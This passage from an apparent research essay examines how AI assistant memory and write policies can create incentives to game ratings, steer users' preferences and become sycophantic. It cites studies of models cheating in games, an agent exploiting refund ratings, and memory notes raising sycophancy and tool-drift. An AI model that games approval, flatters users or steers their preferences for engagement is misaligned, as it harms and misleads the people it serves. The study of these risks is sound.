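Rewriting the lessons caused most of the problem. In another comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it had to keep editing its lessons, 64.0% when it could add and delete entries but not edit them, and 76.6% when it kept the original records. The edits merged problems that only looked alike, or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's web page accompanying the paper, gives the example of a puzzle about recolouring the largest object. The first version of the lesson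 mentioned "max size", but after 50 rounds it referred only to the maximum of an unspecified numeric attribute. Zhang argues that because each rewrite is generated from the last one, the notes drift away from what happened and towards what a lesson usually sounds like.

Keeping everything can also fail. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent that accumulated experiences from successes and failures without consolidating them could lose its early gains and end up performing worse than it did with no memory. The paper's method compares several attempts at the same task before deciding what to save, and it also maintains older entries. With that method, memory still helped GPT-5.6. Both papers find that an agent can get worse as it gathers experience. They seem to disagree about consolidation, but they test different systems.

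These results are evidence against the claim that a store of notes will steadily raise an assistant's score. The write policy is an unreliable update rule, and it can move the agent away from its objective even when the feedback is perfect. But the results don't rule out optimization, since most of the agents improved at first and a process can count as optimization even if it works badly.

These results may also be less reassuring about ratings than about puzzles. Solving a puzzle requires an exact rule, which careless rewriting destroys. A lesson such as "refunds get five stars" is already crude and could survive many rewrites, perhaps losing only the detail that the refund was for a parcel that never arrived. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues didn't study notes about approval.

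### Facts, approval and scores

Whether an assistant with memory has an objective depends on what is stored in its memory and how it is instructed to use that information. A useful check, adapted from Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, is to imagine reversing the feedback, so that users begin to dislike whatever they used to like but still make the same requests.

| System | Does the loop contain an objective? | Effect of reversing users' reactions |
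|---|---|---|
| Stores facts, with no record of reactions | no | none |
| Stores what pleased the user | yes, an implicit one | it may drop the old habit as new reactions build up |
| Has instructions to maximize a score | yes, an explicit one | it can adapt if it receives the score and keeps a record |

The vegetarian user's travel assistant belongs in the first row. It stores her diet and suggests suitable restaurants, and it would keep doing so if she began rating them one star without saying why. Its memory changes its behaviour, but nothing in the loop favours behaviour that scores better. The model's original training may have given it a general tendency to please people, and the notes give it information it can use to please her, but they don't let it discover new ways to earn approval.

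Suppose instead that the notes record a reaction, such as "responded warmly when I praised her draft". The note is only a description, and nobody has told the assistant to maximize anything. But the experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest that models tend to treat a record of approval as a reason to repeat the action, and this tendency turns the description into a target. The objective belongs to the combined system because it depends on both the model's habit of repeating what worked and the notes about what worked for this user.

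In practice, facts are hard to separate from approval. "Prefers short answers" could be something the user said or something inferred from her reactions. OpenAI's stated aims for ChatGPT's memory mostly describe storing facts, but the aim of following preferences could also involve reactions, if the background process infers a preference from a user's delight or irritation. OpenAI hasn't published enough about that process to establish how often this happens.

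An agent instructed to maximize its ratings has the clearest objective, but it can't learn from past ratings without a record of them, so it can only guess what users will like. Higher stakes don't necessarily make a model pursue a score harder, either. Roth and colleagues told models that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, or that they would be replaced if they failed. Neither message changed the rate of cheating much, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under pressure. Most models did cheat more in harder games.

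In the 2020 paper's terms, an incentive that is hidden from the frozen model can be revealed to the system made up of the model, the store and the write policy. The argument that only a change in the weights could reveal it is therefore wrong. But if the store holds only plain facts, the incentive stays hidden, because those facts give the system no way to tell a good result from a bad one.

### Exploiting a rating and changing the person who gives it

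A system can learn to earn higher ratings without changing its users. Customers already liked refunds, and the refund agent exploits that existing weakness in the rating. Auto-induced distributional shift through the user would require the agent's behaviour to change how people act or how they rate a given answer. The incentive that worried Krueger and colleagues would also require the system to be able to learn that such a change raises its ratings.

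A hypothetical example shows why this is harder to learn. A writing assistant can correct a user's draft and explain the corrections, or it can rewrite the whole draft. She rates corrections 0.8 on average. She rates the first rewrite 0.7, because it doesn't sound like her. But after that rewrite she starts to lose the habit of writing for herself, and she rates every later rewrite 0.9. Over eleven drafts, her ratings would total 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 for corrections and 0.7 + 10 × 0.9 = 9.7 for rewrites.

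A store that records each action with its immediate rating contains 0.8 for a correction and 0.7 for a rewrite, so the record favours corrections. To learn that rewrites lead to higher ratings over time, the system would have to connect next month's ratings with today's rewrite. It would also have to rule out other causes, such as a new job that leaves her less time to write, and it has only one person's history to learn from. A product test with thousands of users on each policy could detect the difference much more easily.

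The system could still adopt the strategy by accident. If it happens to rewrite ten drafts in a row, perhaps because she is busy and asks it to, the average recorded rating for rewrites becomes (0.7 + 9 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.88. That is higher than the earlier 0.8 for corrections, so the stored ratings favour rewriting from then on. The programs in the 2020 Q-learning experiment kept cooperating for much the same reason. The writing assistant would be maintaining a change in its user because of the ratings that change produced, without having aimed at it.

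None of the experiments on memory and feedback tested for auto-induced distributional shift in people. The banking customers had fixed goals, and the ten test requests in the refund simulation didn't depend on what had happened to earlier customers. In a real shop, word might spread that complaints lead to refunds, and more people might complain. That would be auto-induced distributional shift, but it can't show up in a test with fixed requests.

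The 2024 essay study comes closest to showing a changed rater. Pan and colleagues had a second copy of the judge score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to those of human readers. The judge in the loop scored the same essays higher, so something about the shared history had affected its ratings. The gap largely disappeared when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, so seeing more history wasn't enough to cause it. The rater was also a language model, and its standards returned to normal as soon as the researchers removed the conversation from its context, which no one can do with a person.

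## Whether choosing what to remember is steering

The refund agent could save every result because each one fitted in a single entry. An assistant that talks to one person for years has to choose what to save, and its write policy determines which facts about her it can use in later conversations. Those choices affect how the assistant treats her, but that doesn't necessarily mean it is steering her, because a write policy can prefer one note to another for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do with changing her.

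### Filtering, selecting and steering

Every write policy filters, because a summary can't hold a whole conversation, and no filter is neutral. *AdaMem* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) points out that importance isn't a fixed property of a fact. For example, a user may want an assistant to remember her manager's final decisions but her partner's emotional reactions. Filtering can also distort, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists drift through repeated summarization among the main risks of memory that agents rewrite. A distorted note may change how the assistant treats someone, but nothing selected the distortion for its effect on that person.

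Developers can also train a write policy to select notes that serve an objective, such as answering questions about past conversations correctly. Its choices are then systematic, though the training may not account for how the notes affect the user.

Steering in the full sense requires the policy to select a note because of the change the note is likely to produce in the user. For example, a policy might record a user's quarrel with her sister because people who dwell on their quarrels confide in the assistant more often.

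One test for steering is whether the system would write the same memory entry if the entry could not affect the user's later behaviour. No source proposes this test for memory. It adapts a suggestion in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) that a system seems to be planning its influence on a person if it adjusts its behaviour to maintain or increase that influence.

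"Later behaviour" can't cover everything the user does, since rating an answer is behaviour too. The test holds fixed whatever the note might change about the user, such as her tastes and habits, but she still reacts to each answer. R(n, u) is the score that note n earns from a user in state u. Her state is uₙ after the note has affected her, and u₀ if it could have no effect. A process that maximizes the score picks the note with the highest R(n, uₙ). The process is steering if a different note has the highest R(n, u₀). The causal-diagram criterion makes a similar comparison between scores, but this test compares the chosen notes, so an incentive too weak to change the choice doesn't count.

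For a frozen policy, this test normally has to include the training that produced the policy, as does Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. A policy that reasons before it writes is an exception. If it picks a different note when told that the notes will go to an archive and never reach the user's assistant, its forecast of the user's reaction was probably part of its reason for the original choice.

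### How Memory-R1 learns what to keep

The policy that decides what to write to memory is commonly a general-purpose model with a long prompt. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead trained one by reinforcement learning.

1. A language model reads a turn of an existing conversation and extracts any information worth remembering.
2. The system retrieves related entries from the memory store.
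3. The memory manager, which is the model in training, chooses to add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing, and it writes any new text.
4. A separate answer model, frozen during this stage, uses the resulting store to answer a question about the conversation.
5. The manager earns a reward if the answer exactly matches the reference answer.

In one version of the training, the manager tries several operations in the same situation, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

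advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of four attempts lead to a correct answer, the average is ½ and the standard deviation is ½, so the successful operations get +1 and the others −1. Training makes the successful ones more likely.

In one example from the paper, a character called Andrew has a dog named Buddy and then adopts another named Scout. The untrained manager treated this as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy. The trained manager updated the entry to include both dogs, which makes it possible to answer how many dogs Andrew has.

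The training set had only 152 questions, all from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations between fictional characters. A language model then graded answers to 1,307 other LoCoMo questions. The trained system, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 62.7%, while Mem0, a widely used memory system that relies on prompts, scored 45.7%.

The conversations, questions and reference answers all existed before training began, so Andrew adopts the same dogs and says the same things whatever the manager writes about him. In the notation of the test, uₙ always equals u₀. This training selects for an objective, but it doesn't steer because it cannot reward the manager for changing anyone.

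The objective still matters a lot. Yan and colleagues also tried training the answer model on a judge's verdict instead of exact matching. When asked whether two characters had studied together, the model trained on exact matches answered "Yes", while the one trained on the judge's verdict added a long explanation. The judge-trained model scored higher with the judge (63.6% against 57.5%), but its wording overlapped less with the reference answers. A write policy's behavior could depend just as much on its reward, even when there is no user to change.

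### Hy-Memory's long-horizon objective

The language used for a more recent system sounds closer to steering. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, describe the ideal memory writer as "a policy for changing an external state under a long-horizon downstream objective". If the external state were the user, this would be a fair description of manipulation. In their equations, though, it is the memory store:

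M′ = T(M, a)

M is the current store, a is what the writer produces, and T is the memory software that carries out the operations. The equations don't make the next piece of conversation depend on a.

The writer first learns from a stronger model's assessment of its output, which teaches it to operate several kinds of memory software. Reinforcement learning follows. The system divides existing conversations into chunks of about ten turns and works through up to five chunks at a time. Eight attempts start from copies of the same store. When they have finished writing, a frozen model answers questions from each store and a frozen judge grades the answers. The attempt with the best total score supplies the store for the next group of chunks. The score for each chunk is

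score = recall + 2 × outcome − 0.3 × penalty

Recall measures answers to questions about that chunk alone. Outcome measures how much the chunk's facts contribute to answers that draw on several chunks. The penalty applies when the store grows too fast.

"Long-horizon" here means that a fact from one session may be needed to answer a question about several sessions. Before this stage, Fei and colleagues prepared about 165,000 questions on single chunks and 61,000 on connections between chunks. They also wrote about 8,600 traps, which penalize the writer for storing things it should have left out, such as an assistant's generic encouragement. The traps may reduce feedback through the store because they discourage the writer from recording the assistant's remarks as facts about the user.

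*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement. A stronger model writes questions and answers for each session before reinforcement learning begins. Training then rewards the model that writes the notes for the accuracy of later answers and penalizes it for poorly sized notes. By the test, none of these three training set-ups rewards steering. This result is narrow because each note-writing model started from a general-purpose model that may already have had habits from earlier training.

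The result also depends on the conversations being fixed. Lam and colleagues write the general objective for memory management as the expected sum of discounted rewards,

J = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ determines how much later rewards count. This formula is compatible with Memory-R1, but also with training on live users, in which case J would include any gains that come from changing them.

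Even a reward for accuracy could become a problem if a company writes its test questions from what each user asks after the notes take effect. Notes that narrow a user's conversations to a few familiar subjects would make the questions easier to answer, which would raise the measured accuracy. The system would then have the same incentive as the news recommender to make people predictable, even though nobody had asked it to maximize engagement. None of the three projects trained a note-writing model this way.

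More precise training could make such an effect easier to learn. Pan and Chen (2026) observe in *Personalized Memory Rubrics* that the same memory operation can have opposite effects for different kinds of user. Their method uses feedback from the end of a run to assign credit to individual steps and users. This should help the writer serve each person better when the feedback is about correct answers, but when it comes from people whom the notes can change, the writer might also learn what changes each of them.

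### Rewards built from people's preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, the same model wrote one answer with access to nine entries from the participant's memories and another without them. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
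|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People did not generally prefer answers that used stored memories about them, and they liked these answers least when the model personalized most heavily. The researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially, so these figures don't estimate how often memory helps in ordinary use.

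They then built a reward model to predict the choices. In one run, it compared the two answers on 12 features, such as whether the remembered facts were relevant and whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. It predicted 72.8% of clear preferences correctly, against 59.6% for a language model asked to judge directly. A developer could use such a model as a training reward, which would make people's approval part of the objective.

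So far the researchers have worked only offline, fitting a model to judgments they collected on stored answers. They have not used it to train an assistant. The model scores how an answer uses memory, not which notes the system should write. If a developer trained a write policy on the model's predictions, the policy would learn to save notes that lead to popular answers. Changing users' tastes would not increase its reward, at least until the developer updated the model with judgments from people the assistant had already influenced.

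Participants' judgments weren't very stable. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time. A developer who measured approval before and after a year of use would need to allow for this much variation before attributing a change to the assistant.

Training with an engagement reward can also hold the user fixed. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), which is about recommendations, not memory, uses a simulator to predict how a particular user would respond "under a fixed history". A write policy trained with a similar simulator might learn to please or hook the simulated user, but not to make her easier to hook.

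### A smoker and a store with room for one note

An invented example shows how the same test applies to different rewards. A user has told her assistant that she wants to quit smoking and, on another day, that she enjoys her evening cigarette. Both statements are true, but the memory store has room for only one, so the write policy must choose which to save.

Suppose first that training rewards answer accuracy. A developer has written ten questions about the user's past conversations, six about her plan to quit and four about her evenings. The quitting note supports six correct answers and the cigarette note supports four, so training favours the quitting note. If most of the questions had been about her evenings, training would have favoured the cigarette note.

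Now suppose training rewards immediate approval. She asks for ideas for a relaxing evening. With the quitting note, the assistant suggests a walk and adds some encouragement about quitting, which she finds nagging. Such answers get an average rating of 0.6. With the cigarette note, it suggests sitting on the balcony with tea and a cigarette, and the average is 0.8, so training favours the cigarette note.

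Return visits depend partly on smoking, because users like her tend to chat with the assistant while they smoke. With the cigarette note, they all keep smoking, and 50% are still using the assistant a month later. With the quitting note, half of them quit. This note is slightly more useful, so 52% of those who keep smoking return, but only 32% of the quitters do, because many of them lose the habit of the evening chat along with the cigarette. The average is (52 + 32) / 2 = 42%, so a company selecting on return visits would choose the cigarette note.

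To apply the test, suppose neither note could affect whether anyone smokes. Everyone who gets the quitting note would then keep smoking, and 52% of them would return, two percentage points more than with the cigarette note.

| What the process rewards | Note it chooses | Choice if the notes could not affect smoking | Steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on fixed questions | quitting | quitting | no |
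| Rating of the next answer | cigarette | cigarette | no |
| Return after a month | cigarette | quitting | yes |

Selecting for return visits favors the cigarette note only because the other note helps people quit. This can happen without anyone at the company knowing the reason.

The table does not show which cases are harmful. Selecting for immediate approval produces the same note, and the user may go on smoking just as long. A health service that chose the quitting note because it helps people quit would also be steering them, but toward something they had asked for.

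A good write policy could often avoid the choice by saving both facts. In another example from Memory-R1, a character loves turtles but is allergic to them. The untrained manager deleted the note that she loves turtles, while the trained one recorded both facts in one entry. Fei and colleagues also test whether a dominant topic has crowded out a smaller detail. The choice can still arise later if the software retrieves only a few notes or the model gives more weight to one half of the entry.

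### Whose preferences should count

The health service and the company both steer, so we can't tell from steering alone whether an influence is legitimate. It is also hard to judge by the smoker's own wishes, because the note may change them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. In one version, training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, so the assistant soothes her worries about her health until she is happy with her diet. She ends up approving of this influence, though it would have horrified her at the beginning.

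Memory makes this a practical design question because a note gives the assistant Alice's earlier instruction as well as her latest request. If the write policy replaces old preferences with new ones, the assistant follows what Alice wants now. If the policy protects the original note, the assistant follows what she wanted when it was written.

The framework represents a person by her cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does. The system's actions can change θ, so the same event can earn a different reward before and after. In another example, showing Bob conspiracy theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but every later one is worth +100, so after n exposures the total is

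−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

If a system adds up Bob's rewards as he feels them, leaving him alone earns 0, and converting him earns more than that from the third exposure on.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, meaning eight answers to the question of whose evaluation the system should maximize.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward making her easier to please |
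| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in her old preferences, or even push her away from them |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her develop further, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that her preferences develop as they would have anyway | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
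| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Can still reward influence that works at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A version of her that someone has judged correct | Someone must make that judgment, and the result can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her, none of whom may end up worse off than if the system did nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

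All eight either allow questionable influence in some cases or are too cautious to be practical. For the smoker, maximizing final reward would allow the assistant to make her a contented smoker. The result of maximizing initial reward would depend on which of her two initial wishes the developer measured. Under ParetoUD, the assistant could remind her about quitting only if every version of her, including the contented smoker, would do at least as well with the reminders as without them.

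The examples are small and invented, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows how people's preferences work, and even then they find no neat answer. They point out that changing the story but keeping the mathematics the same can make the same influence seem desirable. If Bob's conspiracy theories were exercise classes that he hated at first and then loved, many people would want the assistant to persist.

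Under the framework, an assistant influences someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would with a system that does nothing. Applying this to memory requires choosing a baseline. Comparing a user with someone who has no assistant measures the effect of the whole product, while comparing the user with someone whose assistant has an empty memory store isolates the effect of the stored notes.

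This definition is broader than steering. Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, even as a side effect. In the invented example, the accuracy objective favours the quitting note, and that note makes half the users quit. If this also changes how they feel about smoking, the objective creates an incentive for influence under the 2024 definition, even though the note wasn't selected for that effect.

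### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The 2023 analysis by Carroll and colleagues is more useful for comparing particular cases because it separates four things people often combine when they call something manipulation. The example below is again the company that chooses the cigarette note because the note brings users back.

The company's selection process has an incentive to affect smoking because smokers return more often. An incentive alone doesn't amount to manipulation. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a randomly initialized system could, with very low probability, behave in a highly manipulative way.

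Intent is harder to establish. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues review, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it and benefited from it. The company had another policy available, saw the return figures and benefited from them, but it did not foresee that its chosen note would keep people smoking. A less demanding account requires only a systematic pattern that serves an outcome. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent in roughly this way, to distinguish such patterns from incidental manipulation. The steering test fits this account better because it detects choices that depend on an effect, whether or not anyone predicted that effect.

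Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. The smoker may know that her assistant has the cigarette note without knowing that the company chose the assistant's memory policy based on return visits. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

Whether she was harmed depends on whether she would have been better off otherwise, so the choice of baseline matters again. Comparing her with how she was a year ago would blame the assistant for every change. It would also miss the main harm here, that she didn't change when she might have.

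### Visible and editable summaries

Users can, however, read and correct ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers. If the smoker objects to the cigarette note, she can replace it, and then she has chosen what ChatGPT remembers. This is a safeguard, particularly against false notes like the one about the woman who was never vegetarian. It also makes memory less hidden than a recommender's profile of a user.

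But a page of notes doesn't show why the system picked them. The smoker would read "enjoys an evening cigarette" and see that it was true. To notice a problem, she would have to remember something she had said months earlier and wonder why it was missing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) explores a different kind of disclosure, an interface that exposes manipulative tactics during a conversation, and uses shifts in people's beliefs to judge whether it helps. A comparable feature for memory would have to show which notes the system chose from and what its developers had rewarded.

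People also tend to leave defaults alone because it takes less effort. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ-donor forms, where changing the default greatly affects how many people register, even though the choice is visible and easy to change. A memory summary has many more entries than a donor form, and users have to find the page it appears on.

Users could instead tell the system in advance what to remember. Chen and colleagues tested something like this with simulated users. Their agent keeps written rules about what to save from each type of conversation and revises them weekly after feedback, while its weights stay fixed. When users stated their preferences outright, the rules' agreement with those preferences rose from 53.3% in the first week to 95.0% in the tenth. When the agent had to infer preferences from corrected answers, agreement reached only 63.3%, and more of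 the substantial revisions moved the rules away from what the user wanted than towards it.

The agent did not always follow the right rule, even when it had one. With explicit feedback, it saved 93.6% of the facts that users wanted but left out only 20.1% of the distracting details the researchers had planted. A system without such rules left out 10.9%. This suggests that telling current models what to keep works much better than telling them what to ignore. The simulated users never tried to remove a particular note, so the study doesn't show whether a delete button would work.

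Lam and colleagues propose separating the process that changes memories from the one that governs them, and checking for consistency before the system saves anything. The check could catch a note that has drifted from what the user said. It wouldn't help with the smoker, because both of her notes are accurate and either would pass.

Corrections could also become a new training target. If a company rewarded its write policy for notes that users leave unedited, the policy might learn to describe people as they like to see themselves. This is conjecture, since none of these studies used such a reward, but it would turn a control meant for the user into a score for the system, as happens with a thumbs-up.

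Editing can also come too late to correct an earlier influence. Carroll and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that asking people again about their preferences may not undo such an influence, because someone whose preferences have become locked in may ask to stay as she is. If the smoker gives an instruction in her first week, such as "keep reminding me that I want to quit", she does so before the notes could affect her. If she first opens the summary after a year of pleasant evenings on the balcony, she may see nothing to correct.

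## Whether users change or only their records do

If what the smoker wants has changed over the year, she will see nothing to correct when she opens her summary. Memory can cause such a change only if the notes change the assistant's answers and those answers then change her preferences, habits or use of the product. There is plenty of evidence that notes change answers, but much less that those answers change people. Two randomized trials that compared assistants with and without memory found few differences between their users.

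### Memory and agreement

Sycophancy may be the first link, because an assistant that agrees with a user more as it learns about her could change what she expects from advice. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students use the study's chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask a language model, with an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile and tested how five models gave advice with and without it.

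The test questions described ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. A language model labeled the answers, and its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the full conversation | Change with a memory profile |
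|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may matter more than the facts in it. Knowledge of the user can't be the only cause, since unrelated synthetic conversations also made three of the models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points. The results for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, suggest that the effect isn't inevitable.

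In a second test, which used the full conversations and no profiles, the students rated how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. Giving the model a conversation brought the explanations closer to a student's politics only when the model could work out what those politics were.

This study covers only the first link. During the two weeks, the students talked to GPT 4.1 Mini, which had their running conversation but no profile. The researchers built the profiles afterwards and used them to answer questions about other people's conflicts, so the profile-based answers could not influence what the students wrote. Nobody measured whether the students changed. In a closed loop, the profile would shape the advice a student got in the first week, the advice would affect her messages in the second, and those messages would go into the next version of the profile.

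### How a mistake gets into the store

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested commercial memory systems more directly. They wrote 598 short conversations in which a simulated user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or a moral question. Three memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, each extracted notes from the conversations, and a model then answered a related question with those notes in its context. The measure counts only questions that the model got right without any context:

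sycophancy = P(model gives the user's wrong answer | it was right without context)

| What GPT-5.2 had from the earlier conversation | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

All five models in the study became more sycophantic with memory. On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% with the transcript to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. The main cause appears to be extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. The rate with Mem0 was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%), but fell to 6.9% when the simulated user admitted the mistake.

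A change of mind can therefore reach the store if the user states it. The notes also turned 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers on moral questions into correct ones when the user had been right. They pulled answers towards the user's view whether the user was right or wrong.

The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. Each conversation centred on one misconception, and Mem0 returned an average of 1.3 notes for the moral questions. A real user's store would contain many other notes, and most of her questions would have nothing to do with her misconceptions.

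*PersistBench* (2026), another test of long-term memory, gave five models the same 200 prompts with stored memories and, as a control, without them. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy, but the models still failed about 30% of the time on average. Some of those failures may be artefacts, because the judge could see the stored beliefs even when the model couldn't. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) examines whether a model should ignore, limit, update or use a memory it has retrieved.

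### Notes that leak into actions

Notes can also change what an assistant does on a user's behalf. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines how notes affect the settings that agents choose in tool calls. In one example, an agent has a note that its user skims novels. When she asks it to merge a large product catalogue at work, it sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

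Their benchmark has 105 such scenarios, covering five personal traits and seven professional fields. For each scenario, they compared notes about an irrelevant trait, such as impatience, with equally detailed neutral notes. They measured the share of important settings for which the agent chose a worse value than it did without notes. Across eight models, this share was 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait notes and 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones.

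These are worst-case figures, because the researchers repeatedly revised each scenario to produce as much drift as they could in GPT-5.2. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary. When they moved the notes to scenarios with no key words in common, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift, but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. The problem also affects real software. An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 as vulnerable. The researchers then tested 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and induced drift in 42 of the flagged ones and 3 of the others.

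Through tool calls, an agent can also change its later input without changing the memory store or the user's tastes. If quick validation corrupts the catalogue, the user's next message will be a complaint, even though she wants exactly what she wanted before. An investigator who noticed only that her messages had become angrier might mistake this for a change in what she wants.

Developers can weaken the first link without deleting anything. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in Language Models via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues kept the same notes but sorted them into separate subject areas, so that a note about health, for example, would be less likely to affect a question about work. Fixed subject areas reduced leakage between unrelated subjects in six of seven models. Areas tailored to the notes reduced it in all seven, by a modest average of about 8%, while preserving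 the personalization that users wanted.

### Two trials that switched memory on and off

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the larger of the two trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. About 2,000 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For 999 of them, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. For the other 997, it started afresh each day. The researchers also varied how warm the model was and whether people discussed personal matters or government policy.

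People noticed the memory, rating how much the AI seemed to remember them at 83.6 out of 100 with it and 33.0 without. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model, or on their emotional and social health. It did shift their view of the AI slightly from tool toward friend (by 2.98 points out of 100), and it made AI assistants seem slightly more conscious to them (by 4.53 points).

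In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. The AI had summaries of previous sessions for one group, a profile from a questionnaire for another and no personal information for the third. People in all three groups felt closer to the AI as the week went on. Memory didn't make them feel any closer, accept more of the AI's impossible suggestions or report more intimate conversations.

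A few other measures did differ. People in the memory group disclosed more pieces of personal information as the days passed and accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions. They also became less inclined than the control group to think it acceptable to seek advice or care from chatbots, the opposite of what someone worried about dependence would expect. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests, so some may be chance findings.

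Differences between the groups can easily be misattributed to memory. After the first session, people in the memory group were less willing to take the AI's advice than people in the control group, even though the assistant had no memories of them yet. The gap may have come from the assistant's instructions, which differed between the groups.

### How much the null results rule out

Neither trial could rule out small effects. In the four-week trial, the 95% confidence interval for the friend rating ran from 0.47 to 5.50 points, or about 2.5 points either side of the estimate. In the five-day trial, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session without memory, and memory added an estimated 0.03 (standard error 0.03). The resulting interval, roughly −0.03 to 0.09, is compatible both with no effect and with memory speeding up the rise by about half.

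If memory affects users only through the answers they get, we should expect small effects. Suppose a user's tastes would shift by 6 points over a month if all of her answers were agreeable rather than none. If memory makes an additional 33% of answers agreeable, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4, and the effect is proportional, her tastes shift by 0.33 × 6 = 2 points. A trial with a margin of 2.5 points could easily miss a shift that small, although it might add up over a year.

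Both trials also used a fixed instruction to summarize earlier conversations, and nobody had selected the summaries for their effect on ratings or return visits. The trials therefore test whether ordinary memory changes people as a side effect, and provide little evidence about what a write policy would do if a company had chosen it because users kept coming back. They also don't show whether memory increases voluntary use, since the researchers paid participants to attend. Kirk and colleagues also measured how much the AI swayed people's moral judgments and charitable donations, but reserved those results for a separate paper.

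### People can change without memory

The second link doesn't depend on memory, and studies that vary the assistant's manner provide better evidence for it. In the four-week trial, people first rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones. Their ratings of the same manner had changed, which is concept shift. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to the models.

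The warm models also increased people's sadness at the end of each week's conversations by about 6 points, and their intention to seek AI companionship by a similar amount. A company whose outer loop selects on later engagement ratings would be penalized for the boredom that a warm model causes, but one that selects on return visits might benefit from the increased desire for companionship, even among people who enjoyed the conversations less.

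Warmth overlaps with sycophancy. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model across a slightly wider range of warmth than they used in the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Akbulut and colleagues also review experiments by others in which sycophantic advice reduced people's prosocial intentions in conflicts and, over time, their satisfaction with human company. Together with the research on memory profiles, these results make it plausible that stored notes lead a model to agree more with users, and that this agreement changes the users. But each experiment tested a different step, with different models and people, and neither memory trial tested sycophancy.

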